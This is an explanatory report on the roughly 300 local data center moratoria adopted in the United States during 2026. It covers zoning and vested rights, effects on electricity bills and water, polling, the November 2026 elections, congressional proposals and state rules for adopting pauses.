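# Local data center moratoria in the United States, November 2026

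## Data centers, zoning and what a moratorium is

A data center moratorium, often called a pause, is a temporary ban on new data centers. While it runs, a town, city or county stops accepting, processing or approving applications to build them, and its staff are meant to use the time to write rules for later applications. Around 300 American local governments adopted or extended a moratorium between January and the autumn of 2026. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) traces the recent run to a handful of pauses on cryptocurrency mining in Washington State in 2018, before the AI boom. Local governments have also used moratoria against solar farms, wind turbines and grid batteries.

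### What a data center takes from a place, and what it brings

A data center is a building full of computers and the storage, networking, power and cooling equipment they need. Email, banking, video and AI all depend on data centers. The United States has more than 4,000 operating or under development, according to MATR's *Data centers are reshaping communities across America* (2026), and Denver alone has about 50. Most are modest in size, but the fights of 2026 are mainly about hyperscale data centers, very large facilities that often draw 100 megawatts or more, though each local law sets its own threshold. Local Progress' *No Buildout For Billionaires* (2026), a guide for local officials who want to stop or slow construction, describes hyperscale sites with thousands of servers that often sprawl over a million square feet (about 23 acres) of floor space.

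A data center's main demand is for electricity. Megawatts (MW) measure the rate at which a site uses electricity at a given moment, and megawatt-hours (MWh) measure the total it has used. One MWh is one megawatt for one hour. A 100 MW site running at full power for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 100 × 8,760 = 876,000 MWh. An average American home uses very roughly 10 to 11 MWh a year, so the site would use as much as some 80,000 to 88,000 homes. Westword, a Denver newspaper, quotes a similar Pew Research Center figure of 100,000 households for one AI-focused hyperscale center. The 876,000 MWh is the most a 100 MW site could use in a year, and real sites seldom run at full power every hour.

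National figures for data center electricity use quickly become outdated. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, estimated that US data centers used about 176 million MWh in 2023, a little over 4 percent of the country's total. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts (38,000 MW) of new capacity to come online in 2027, according to its audit of the US buildout, which Tom's Hardware reported in October 2026 in *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Running at full power all year, which it won't do, that capacity would use about 333 million MWh, nearly twice the 2023 total.

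Water use is harder to generalize about because it depends on how a site is cooled. Some designs recirculate their water or cool with air, and use far less than others. Outsiders often can't check how much a site uses. Several states have tried to make data centers more open about their energy and water use, but UC Davis researchers found that most of the bills have failed. California's governor vetoed one that would have required operators to disclose their water use.

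A data center also needs equipment around the building and affects its surroundings. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the moratorium law drafted in Memphis, Tennessee, names backup generators, substations, battery storage and cooling equipment, as well as wastewater, stormwater, emergency services, traffic, lighting, vibration, noise and air quality. Generators come up at nearly every hearing. A data center has to keep running when the grid fails, so a large one keeps a bank of engines on site, usually diesel, and has to test them regularly.

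In return, the community gets construction work, a smaller number of permanent jobs, and property tax. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned in Commercial Property Executive's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?* that states that impose a moratorium may lose long-term investment, high-wage jobs and tax revenue. According to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*, some types of data center need steady support from local contractors, while others need little upkeep and mostly create temporary work during construction. Property tax can be the larger benefit because the buildings and equipment are worth so much, unless the government has granted a tax abatement (a waiver or reduction of the tax) to attract the project.

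### Who decides what

Several bodies share the decisions about a data center. The city or county regulates land use, so it decides whether the building may go on a given parcel, how tall and loud it may be, and how far it must be from the nearest house. The state's public utility commission, which regulates power companies, decides on electricity rates and therefore how much of the cost of new lines and power plants ordinary customers pay. The utility decides whether it can connect the site, when, and with what new equipment. The state legislature decides on state tax breaks, though cities and counties can often add their own.

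California's legislature ordered its utilities commission to find out whether residents' bills included data centers' energy costs, according to UC Davis researchers. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) reports that Texas stopped new data center connections to its grid pending an audit. Arizona's governor signed a three-year halt on new sales tax breaks for data centers. In July 2026, New York's governor went furthest by pausing state environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more for up to a year. Officials and reporters also call several of these state measures "moratoria," but a local moratorium concerns permission to use land.

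Preemption is the power of a state or the federal government to override local law. States have more direct control over cities and counties because local governments get their powers from the state. The Trump administration's AI policy framework calls for lawmakers to preempt state AI laws and speed up construction, but according to The Regulatory Review, it arguably leaves state data center laws in place.

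Residents who are angry about their power bills usually complain to the city council, which meets nearby and takes public comment. In most places the council has no vote on power rates, though it has more say where the city owns the electric utility. It does vote on land use, so complaints about electricity and water tend to lead to zoning laws.

### Zoning, and why a town might need to stop the clock

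A zoning ordinance is a local law that divides land into districts and sets out which uses are allowed in each, and on what conditions. A use is by-right if the town must approve any application that meets the written rules, without a discretionary vote. Other uses require a conditional use permit, which many places call a special use permit. Officials grant these permits case by case, usually after a public hearing, and can attach conditions.

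One of the most common local responses is to make data centers a conditional use instead of allowing them by right. Tech Policy Press' *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States* reports that Loudoun and Fairfax counties in Virginia have done this, and that the new process includes site assessments, noise studies and hearings. Other places have removed data centers from the permitted uses in some areas, which effectively bans them there. A council can make either change without first declaring a moratorium. By August 2026, a National League of Cities tracker had found at least 28 city and county governments with data center ordinances, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026).

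A moratorium gives a town time to update its zoning rules for data centers. Many zoning ordinances don't list data centers as a use, and Bommarito ties the surge in moratoria in early 2026 to large campus proposals in communities with such ordinances. A planner there may have to treat a campus as a warehouse or a light industrial building, which may well be a by-right use in an industrial district. The town can rewrite its ordinance, but that takes drafting, notice, planning commission review and hearings, and a developer can file under the old rules in the meantime.

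Developers can benefit from filing early because of vested rights, which protect a project from later changes in the law once it has reached a certain stage. In some states a complete application is enough, while in others the developer needs a permit and must also have spent a substantial amount of money relying on it. If a town announces stricter rules for next spring but keeps accepting applications until then, developers have a reason to vest before the rules change. Under a moratorium, the town stops accepting applications in the meantime. The law firm Perkins Coie (2026) similarly describes the purpose of a moratorium as allowing time for studies, permitting reforms and new rules.

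### The parts of a pause

A pause has six parts, in this order: a trigger, adoption, coverage (with its exemptions), a study period, expiry or extension, and permanent rules. The one-year pause that Denver's city council approved in May 2026 shows how these parts fit together and where one can fail to lead to the next.

A particular project often prompts a moratorium. In *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker*, Adhikari (2026) reviewed local meeting records for GatherGov, a company that monitors such meetings for paying clients, and found that places with a live application were the most likely to seek a permanent ban, while places acting in advance tended to choose a study period. Denver had a contested CoreSite facility already under construction in the Globeville Elyria-Swansea neighborhood. Boise, Idaho, had no application for a "mega data center" when its council adopted a pause on November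 10.

A council or county board normally adopts a moratorium by vote, and state law often limits how long it can last. Denver's vote was unanimous. The length can strongly affect whether a moratorium passes. In Memphis, a longer pause failed in October when the council split 6-6, and the council then passed a 135-day pause by 7-5. Across the country, most pauses run from 6 to 18 months, by Adhikari's count, and 12 months is the most common first term.

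A moratorium's wording determines which projects it covers. *Denver City Council Approves a One-year Moratorium on Data Centers* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that Denver stopped accepting, processing and approving zoning permits, site development plans and amendments for data centers. The city exempted facilities that mainly serve telecommunications and projects that already had their permits. The CoreSite building, the most contested project in the city, had its permits, so the pause did not affect it. Existing data centers continued to operate as before. Edmond, Oklahoma, adopted a broader pause, under which it refuses rezoning and building-permit applications for building, expanding or operating data centers.

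Officials are meant to use the study period to learn about what they are regulating. Denver's ordinance set up a working group on noise, air pollution, energy use and zoning, News From The States reports. The city did not start recruiting members from utilities, labor, industry, advocacy groups and residents until August, so the group had no members for about the first quarter of the year-long moratorium. The Urban Institute, a Washington research organization, has published a checklist for officials. *25 Questions for States and Cities to Ask During a Moratorium* (Balu, 2026) covers what they should ask, whom they should involve and which tools they have.

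A pause can expire before new rules are ready. Denver's ends on May 21, 2027, and its working group should report by then, but the council takes up the resulting policies in the summer, according to Axios' *Colorado communities split on data center boom* (2026). Unless the council extends the pause or moves faster, Denver will have neither a pause nor new rules for some weeks. Oklahoma City's pause lasts until the end of 2026 or until the city updates its zoning code, as Kiowa County Press' *More cities are pressing pause on data centers as local backlash grows* reports. An early update would therefore end the pause early, but a late one would still leave a gap. The more usual remedy is an extension, such as the one Edmond's council approved 5-0 on November 9, which keeps its pause in place until June 30, 2027.

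The official purpose of a moratorium is to produce permanent rules. Social Circle, Georgia, let its pause lapse once it had passed data center regulations, and Logan County, Colorado, moved to adopt regulations so that it could lift its own. But some pauses become bans. Monterey Park, California, went from a moratorium to a permanent ban in June 2026, with more than 88 percent of voters in favor, and Adhikari suspects that a pause is also heading toward a ban if it keeps getting renewed while its study never finishes. A developer reading an ordinance on the day it passes can't always tell whether the pause will end in regulations or a ban.

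### How many pauses there are

Nobody keeps an official register of local data center moratoria. The best dated count with a published method is from Adhikari, who reported on September 10, 2026, that 270 cities and counties had adopted a moratorium since January and another 25 had extended one, for a total of 295. The data came from GatherGov, which collects agendas, minutes and recordings from more than 9,000 local governments and used an AI model to sort what it found by stage, from a resident's request up to an adopted law. Georgia had the most places in a formal process, with 45, followed by North Carolina with 39 and Florida with 37. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by early August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

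The figure counts adoptions, so it includes pauses that may have ended, such as one adopted in February for 45 days. GatherGov found only three expiries and five repeals, which looks low for a set that includes such short pauses. Its stages also add up to 647 jurisdictions, while its headline total is 632, so it has probably counted some places twice. The company sells early warnings about moratoriums to developers, which gives it a reason to find many of them. Still, SemiAnalysis, which argues in its audit that the pauses matter much less than people think, also uses a number above 300. Such similar counts from two companies with opposite leanings are decent evidence that about 300 pauses have been adopted. The number in force on any one day is probably somewhat lower. Interconnected's *fear of ai bubble could pop the bubble*, a newsletter by an investor who keeps a public dashboard, reported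 183 active local pauses at some point after New York's July order, up from 55 in April.

Other published counts are much larger or much smaller, mostly because they cover different things. ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) includes permanent bans as well as pauses. The news site Heatmap's total of more than 530, cited in Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?*, includes every local law that bans or restricts data centers. In August, the law firm McGuireWoods put the number of local governments with bans or restrictions at "more than 100", which is hard to reconcile with any other figure. Bommarito's inventory has the most thorough method, drawing on some 4,400 original documents, and its full data are public. However, it stops in April 2026, and its 148 measures in force include pauses on solar,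 wind, batteries and cryptocurrency mining.

All of these counts predate the November elections. Boise adopted its pause a week after the vote, and San Jose, California, adopted a temporary ban on November 17 while it drafts new standards (Menconi, 2026, *San Jose enacts temporary data center moratorium*).

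## Why voters turned against data centers and what the 2026 midterms changed

Opposition to data centers grew quickly in 2026. In January, more Americans supported having a data center within three miles of their home than opposed it. By October, half opposed it. On November 3, local voters sided against data centers on nearly every ballot measure, and Democrats who had campaigned against data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Measurements support some of the residents' complaints much better than others.

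### Electricity bills

Voters' most common worry about data centers is higher electricity bills. In a late October TrueDot.ai poll that OpenAI paid for, 23 percent of 1,952 registered voters chose this concern, compared with 15 percent each for AI harms and grid strain and 13 percent for water. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) presents these results alongside a University of Houston poll in which 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their bill.

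A data center can raise other people's bills even if it pays for all the electricity it uses. In much of the country, grid operators pay power plants to be available when demand peaks, on top of paying for electricity. PJM, the largest operator, covers 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois and sets this "capacity" price by auction. It forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve, and accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough. The most expensive offer it accepts sets the price for all of them. New plants take years to build, so when the forecast jumps, PJM has to accept much more expensive offers, and customers whose use hasn't changed pay the higher price too.

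PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year. A household that draws 2 kilowatts at the peak accounts for about $21 of capacity in the first year (0.002 megawatts × 365 days × $28.92) and about $197 in the second. If its supplier passes on the full cost, the household pays nearly $15 more a month. In 2025, Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's market, calculated what the auction would have cost without data centers and attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total to them. After the December 2025 auction, it attributed $23.1 billion to them over three auctions, almost half the total cost. Some of that cost comes from forecast demand from data centers that have not been built and may never be.

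New lines and power plants can also raise bills. A utility recovers their cost over decades through its rates, often from all its customers. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an environmental advocacy group, found in 2025 that utilities in seven PJM states had passed on $4.3 billion of transmission costs for connecting data centers, from projects approved in 2024. If a data center closes early or uses less power than it requested, the remaining customers have to pay the unrecovered costs, unless the data center's contract prevents that.

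But a big new customer can also lower everyone's rates. Suppose a utility has $1 billion a year in fixed costs and sells 10 million MWh, which works out to $100 per MWh. A 100 MW data center running at full power all year would add 876,000 MWh. If serving it requires $50 million a year of new equipment, the fixed cost per MWh falls to about $96.50. If it requires $150 million, the fixed cost rises to about $106. The data center lowers other customers' rates as long as the new equipment costs less than about $88 million a year.

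Wiser and colleagues (2025), at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, found that states where electricity demand grew more between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. Each 10 percent of demand growth was associated with a price about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. That may partly reflect big customers moving to states with cheap power, and most of the period came before PJM's price spike. The consultancy E3, in a 2025 study commissioned by Amazon, estimated that a typical 100 MW Amazon data center pays its utility $3.4 million a year more than it costs to serve.

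These findings are compatible because new demand spreads fixed costs when a grid has spare capacity but raises prices for everyone when capacity is short. Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, may move from the first situation to the second. Its legislature's audit commission, JLARC, concluded in December 2024 that data centers were paying their fair share under existing rates, but projected that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical household's electricity bill by 2040.

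The complaint that data centers raise electric bills is well founded in PJM's territory but much weaker in places with spare power. People also blame data centers for increases that have other causes, such as fuel prices, storm damage and the replacement of old lines. Consumer Reports found that electric bills had risen for about 80 percent of people who had lived in the same home for three years, and many of them live nowhere near a new data center.

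### Water, noise, air and farmland

Data centers use a small share of the nation's water. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that they used about 17 billion gallons on site in 2023, or 48 million a day, while American public water systems supply roughly 39 billion gallons a day. Generating electricity for data centers used about twelve times as much water as the sites did. A single site can still take a large share of a small town's supply. Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the water in The Dalles, Oregon, in 2021. JLARC found that most data centers in Virginia used no more water than a large office building, but a few used far more, so a council needs to know a proposed site's design to judge how much water it would use.

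Noise is a problem mainly for the nearest neighbors. According to JLARC, it is generally not loud enough to damage hearing, but cooling equipment runs day and night, and the constant hum can make life miserable for them. National averages don't capture this, because a few hundred feet can determine whether the noise is a problem.

How much a data center pollutes the air depends heavily on whether its engines are for emergencies or everyday power. JLARC found that backup diesel generators in Northern Virginia ran rarely and emitted far less than their permits allowed. Some AI companies, however, have installed gas turbines to run their sites while they wait for a grid connection. After Elon Musk's company xAI did this in Memphis, University of Tennessee researchers analyzed satellite data for Time magazine in 2025 and found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels immediately around the site had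 risen 79 percent, though average levels had risen only 3 percent. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) connects the November results to anger over pollution and utility costs, and to a fight that Black environmental organizers have waged for years.

The argument that data centers threaten the food supply by taking farmland is weak. In February the council in Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centers. A thousand campuses of that size would take up 546,000 acres, about 0.06 percent of the country's 880 million acres of farmland. But most people who object to a campus on the next farm are objecting to what it would do to the place where they live, however small its share of the country's farmland.

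### Secrecy, tax breaks and distrust of AI

Developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements before discussing a project. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, examined 31 Virginia localities with data centers and found such agreements in 25. Developers want secrecy because publicity can raise land prices, but residents may not learn who wants to build, or how much water they want, until the deal is nearly done. In TrueDot's survey, 28 percent of voters said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23 percent who cited the data centers themselves. Voters have punished councils for not listening, most severely in Independence, Missouri, where three members who had backed a project lost their seats.

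Claims about tax breaks are easier to check. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes an estimate by Good Jobs First, a group critical of corporate subsidies, that the Texas sales tax exemption will cost $3.3 billion. The exemption does cost Texas money, but how much of that is wasted depends on how many of the data centers would have come without it, which nobody can observe directly.

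Distrust of AI probably adds to the opposition, but people can oppose a data center without distrusting AI. In an October CNBC poll, nearly 55 percent of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulation, but only 29 percent would support a data center within 10 miles of their home, and 40 percent would oppose it (Political Wire, *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash*, 2026). Worry about AI's environmental effects has grown. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about these effects, up from 41 percent a year earlier (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, 2026).

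### How opposition varies by wording, distance and party

The clearest evidence of a change in opinion comes from POLITICO, which asked several times during the year about a data center within three miles of the respondent's home. Support fell from 37 percent in January to 24 percent in July, while opposition rose from 28 percent to 41 percent, according to *Boy, Do Voters Hate Data Centers* (2026), a post on Electoral-vote.com. Opposition reached 50 percent in October, according to POLITICO's *Poll: Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026).

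Other pollsters found between 46 and 76 percent opposed. The lowest figure is from an August poll by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, in which 26 percent supported data centers. Every other kind of development in that poll had more supporters than opponents, including solar farms (47 to 22 percent) and wind farms (43 to 22). CNBC's October poll, which asked about a site near the respondent's home, found 63 percent opposed and 13 percent in favor. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) cites a May Gallup poll in which seven in ten opposed an AI data center in their own community. Exit polls by NBC and CBS both put opposition at 76 percent. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, published on November 23, reports less opposition than the exit polls.

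Much of this spread probably comes from how easy each poll made it to give no opinion. In the August poll, 28 percent took neither side. The exit polls also cover only people who voted. POLITICO's 50 percent at three miles and CNBC's 63 percent at ten therefore don't show that people mind a data center more when it is farther away.

Stockton University measured how opposition changes with proximity by asking the same New Jersey voters about three places. They split 40 to 40 on data centers nationally, while 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent opposed them in their own town. That looks like ordinary not-in-my-backyard opposition, though data centers lacked majority support even nationally.

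Democrats are the most opposed to data centers, but most independents and Republicans oppose them too. In the CBS exit poll, 87 percent of Democrats, 78 percent of independents and 62 percent of Republicans opposed a data center in their community. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) described attitudes in July as more hostile and more polarized than six months earlier. For a county commission in a Republican area, the Republican figure still matters most.

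### Local ballot measures on November 3

Lundry, who built a tracker for local data center measures, counted 47 of them in 10 states, including 21 in Ohio. Supporters of restrictions won 46, with 73 percent of roughly 260,000 votes. Most news outlets counted 41 measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that supporters of restrictions lost one of those 41, while Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that they lost two.

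Voters opposed data centers most strongly when asked about them directly. The side favoring restrictions averaged 81 percent on ten advisory questions about whether people wanted data centers, and 79 percent on six votes about specific projects. Wilmington's voters overturned all four of their council's rezonings with about 80 percent of the vote, even though the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed. Support averaged 74 percent for seven moratoria and pauses, all in Maine, and 51 percent for five measures that only changed procedures and never mentioned data centers. One of those five, a rule in Harwood, North Dakota, that would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects, was the clear exception in Lundry's count. About 75 percent of Harwood's 430 voters rejected it.

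Most of these places voted because residents had organized to get a vote or because a project was already in dispute, so they aren't a random sample, and 260,000 votes is a tiny share of a national electorate. But the exit polls found similar opposition across the country, and a Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction. A council that adopts a pause is unlikely to be acting against its voters' wishes.

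### Did data centers decide the bigger races?

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that AI-industry political groups gained little from their spending. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after calling for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, and Maine's, Hannah Pingree, had also called for statewide pauses, and Ruddock expected the winners in Kansas and Alaska, where votes were still being counted, to do the same. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all data center hot spots.

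The less prominent election for Georgia's Public Service Commission may have the most direct effect on power bills, because the commission regulates electricity rates. Democrats flipped two of its five seats in 2025 and a third in November 2026, which gave them control for the first time since 1996.

In Arizona, Democrats won the governorship and both chambers of the legislature, their first trifecta in 60 years. Governor Katie Hobbs wants to make the state's three-year halt on new tax breaks permanent, and other Democratic leaders, including the attorney general, are discussing a statewide pause. But Boan (2026), in *Arizona Democrats Call For Data Center Moratorium In 2027*, reports that the state approved 107 applications for the tax break before the halt took effect, and that the incoming Republican leader in the Senate argues Democrats can't stop the projects already under way. Priest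 (2026), in *Data center regulation could be first test of Arizona's new Democratic trifecta*, credits the backlash with helping Democrats win but expects regulation to cause friction early on.

It is much harder to establish how many of these results depended on data centers. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more said the same of government corruption (90 percent), the cost of living (89 percent), the war in Iran (74 percent) and immigration enforcement (73 percent). In TrueDot's survey, only 3 percent named data centers as their most important issue, which placed the issue 14th out of 15.

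TrueDot also tested the effect of question wording. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some." It asked the other half first whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and then how much. In that half, 33 percent reported any influence. OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but the random split is a sound method, and the result suggests that the exit polls overstate how much the issue mattered.

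Individual races don't settle the question either. Newsweek rated members of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were AI "boosters." That figure means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who won, since the party as a whole leans toward supporting data centers. (In the Senate, Newsweek gives two of five defeated Republicans as 60 percent, but it is 40.) By contrast, Reason cites an analysis in which Democrats who emphasized data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. The Democrats who did worse may have been running in harder districts, or against Republicans who had also turned against data centers. In Michigan, Republican Mike Rogers backed a pause in August and still lost his Senate race.

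*Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) argues that data centers affected the result in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district, where Democrats won by surprise. The issue may also have mattered in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by about five points after calling him "the face of data centers." The Republicans' Senate campaign committee had warned in August that Husted could lose over the issue. Yet in POLITICO's October poll, 46 percent of Americans didn't know where their House candidate stood on data centers, so those positions could hardly have affected their votes. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) found that most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats, but that most Republicans opposed a local data center and still voted Republican.

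Lundry offers the most likely explanation, that the election was about the cost of living and data centers were the part of it people could see and vote against. Data centers may have decided a few close races, but Democrats would probably have done very well without the issue. Politicians have drawn a stronger conclusion. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that Climate Power, a campaign group, is promoting a poll that gives Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters.

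### The response in Congress

Few members of Congress supported a national moratorium in the summer of 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill in March to pause new data centers while lawmakers wrote rules for AI, but on July 1 Siegel and Portuondo (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* that it wasn't on the House energy committee's agenda. In September the House passed a much milder bill by a wide margin. It would have made state regulators consider requiring data centers to cover the cost of the electricity they use, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). Senate Democrats blocked Senator Jon Husted's version five weeks before the election (Sivak and Merino, 2026, *Dems deny GOP a midterm win by blocking Husted data center bill*).

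A week after the election, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri became the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium, listing it among the things Senate Republicans should do in the six weeks before they lose their majority. A spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the pause should last until Congress guarantees "no rate increases" (report reproduced in VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley*). Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez tied their pause to AI regulation, so the two sides agree on stopping construction but not on the conditions for resuming it. In February, Hawley had cosponsored the GRID Act with Democrat Richard Blumenthal. The act would require data centers to have their own power source and disclose their utility use, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

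On November 17, leading and incoming House Democrats also called for a national moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports one and is in line to become chair in January. The current chair, Republican Brett Guthrie, remains firmly opposed, according to Patteson and Merino's *Daily on Energy* (2026). Even if both chambers passed a moratorium in 2027, President Trump could veto it. He has backed data centers more strongly than almost any other national politician, and in October he proposed that developers pay host communities a "dividend" to win them over.

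A federal moratorium would override towns that want a data center. Efforts to force unwilling towns to accept one have made less headway. Husted's bill left the decisions with the states, and Trump's AI framework mainly targets state AI laws. State legislatures have overridden local zoning to get more housing built, but Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argued in September that they are unlikely to do the same for something as unpopular as data centers. The November results make such overrides even less likely.

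## How a local government adopts a pause and how long it may last

Salt Lake City's council adopted a six-month pause on data centers in the same week it put the measure on its agenda. Memphis' council took nine weeks and ended up with a much shorter pause than it started with. A Texas city would need at least 88 days before its pause could begin. Much of the difference comes from state statutes and city charters, which set the majority a council needs, the notice it must give and when the pause expires.

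### Where the power comes from

A city or county gets its powers from its state, usually in one of two ways. Under home rule, it can legislate on local matters unless state law forbids it, and a home rule city can often adopt a pause under its general power to protect health and safety. Without home rule, a local government can do only what a state statute authorizes, so it has to base a pause on a statute, either one written for moratoria or the state's general zoning law.

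A home rule city must still follow a moratorium statute that covers it. California's statute expressly includes charter cities, the state's name for home rule cities, according to FindLaw's January 2026 version. Minnesota's planning law also covers cities with home rule charters, according to the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes. San Jose and Minneapolis both have charters, so their states' laws apply to them.

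An ordinance is a local law, while a resolution or motion usually states the council's position or instructs staff. The zoning ordinance establishes by-right uses, and a council can generally suspend an ordinance only by passing another one. If it passes only a resolution, a developer can argue that the old zoning still entitles its project to approval.

New Orleans is an exception because its council used motions in January 2026 to ban data centers for a year and start work on new zoning rules. A motion can impose a ban only where local law gives it that effect. WTOP's *New Orleans City Council bans data centers for a year* (2026) reports that the zoning code didn't define data centers and council member JP Morrell thought a permanent ban would need a definition.

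A city can also restrict development by limiting water use. In March, Salt Lake City capped nonresidential water use at 200,000 gallons a day for six months, partly to obstruct an immigration detention center, and in September it made a cap permanent. Such a cap can stop a data center that uses a lot of water, even if it doesn't mention data centers, but an air-cooled one could stay under the limit.

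### From request to vote

A council member usually proposes a pause, but sometimes the mayor does. City of Knoxville's *City Council Approves North Waterfront Plan, Data Center Moratorium* (2026) records that Mayor Indya Kincannon requested a one-year pause in July, when nobody had proposed a new data center there. In Lansing, Michigan, the argument began over a downtown project proposed by the company Deep Green. Deep Green withdrew its proposal in April, and the council received a draft moratorium later that month. The council passed a 182-day pause 7-1 in July, according to Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026).

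The city attorney or other staff then draft the ordinance, and the city gives notice of a hearing. In Raleigh, North Carolina, which moved at an ordinary pace, the council asked for a draft on September 15, 2026, and scheduled the hearing for October 6, three weeks later. The City of Raleigh's *City Council to Hold Public Hearing on Temporary Moratorium* (2026) linked to the draft and listed a total of 30 minutes for speakers.

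Hearings let residents and landowners object before the law changes, but notice also gives developers a reason to file quickly. Some cities leave little time between the hearing and the vote. Savannah, Georgia, listed both the hearing and the adoption of its moratorium on the agenda for August 27, so the council could hear the public and vote at one meeting (City of Savannah, *Public Hearing on Adoption of an Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium*, 2026, and the companion adoption item).

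Many charters also require two or three "readings" of an ordinance, each at a separate council meeting. An emergency procedure can shorten this process. Oklahoma City's manager, Freeman (2026), sent the council an ordinance to introduce and adopt at a single meeting on April 21. Norman, Oklahoma, declared an emergency in its ordinance but still used two readings (City of Norman, *Staff Report*, 2026).

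An emergency clause also lets an ordinance take effect without the usual wait. In California, an ordinary city ordinance takes effect 30 days after final passage, which gives a developer a month to file an application. *Elections Code section 9235*, as published by Public.Law, exempts an urgency ordinance from the wait if it states the facts that make it urgent and four-fifths of the council votes for it.

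State law may require the council to give written reasons, called findings. California requires findings that there is "a current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare and that approving more permits would cause it. The city of Huntington Park lost a case over this requirement in 2019. It had adopted an urgency moratorium after receiving inquiries about charter schools, and AK Land Law's *Mere inquiries about potential land uses is insufficient* (2019) explains that the court ruled the inquiries were not enough. The California Attorney General's letter *Urgency Ordinances and Ministerial Approval of Housing Projects* (2023) cites the case as authority that an ordinance without the required showing is invalid.

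A California city that adopts a pause before anyone applies has less evidence of an immediate threat. Waiting for an application with figures for generators, noise and water gives the city better evidence, but by then the developer may be closer to obtaining vested rights.

Most councils can adopt a pause by a simple majority, but California's moratorium statute requires four-fifths and Texas requires three-fourths of all members. San Jose's council, for example, has 11 members, including the mayor, so under California's four-fifths rule an urgency moratorium needs nine votes and three members can block it.

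The last part is a work plan for the months that follow. Our Tupelo's *Jackson passes state’s first data center moratorium* reports that the ordinance in Jackson, Mississippi, which passed 5-2, commits the council to identifying suitable sites and investigating how a data center would affect the city. Residents and courts can measure the city's progress against such a plan. Without one, a council can reach the end of its pause with little accomplished and ask for more time.

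### How state law sets the clock

In Utah, a city council can adopt a temporary land use regulation without consulting its planning commission. It must first find a "compelling, countervailing public interest," unless the area has no land use rules, according to Counsel Stack's *Temporary land use regulations* (2026). The regulation can last up to six months, and local codes that copy the state's wording, such as the West Point Municipal Code, include the same limit.

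Salt Lake City used almost all of that time when its council voted unanimously on November 17, 2026, for a 180-day pause, which will last until about May 16, 2027. KSL's *Salt Lake City passes 6-month pause on data centers, seeks future adjustments* links the vote to a project in Northpoint, the city's last rural edge. An architect applied for a building permit in June, and a Florida company, Qlevr, sought a state air permit for the same site in September. Council member Victoria Petro said city leaders hadn't noticed the project until recently. Salt Lake County's own moratorium, adopted in September, covered only unincorporated land, so it didn't apply to Northpoint. The June application may already have given the project vested rights, in which case the city's pause wouldn't apply to the project that prompted it.

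Utah's legislature meets early in the year, and KSL notes that new state rules could take effect before the city's pause ends.

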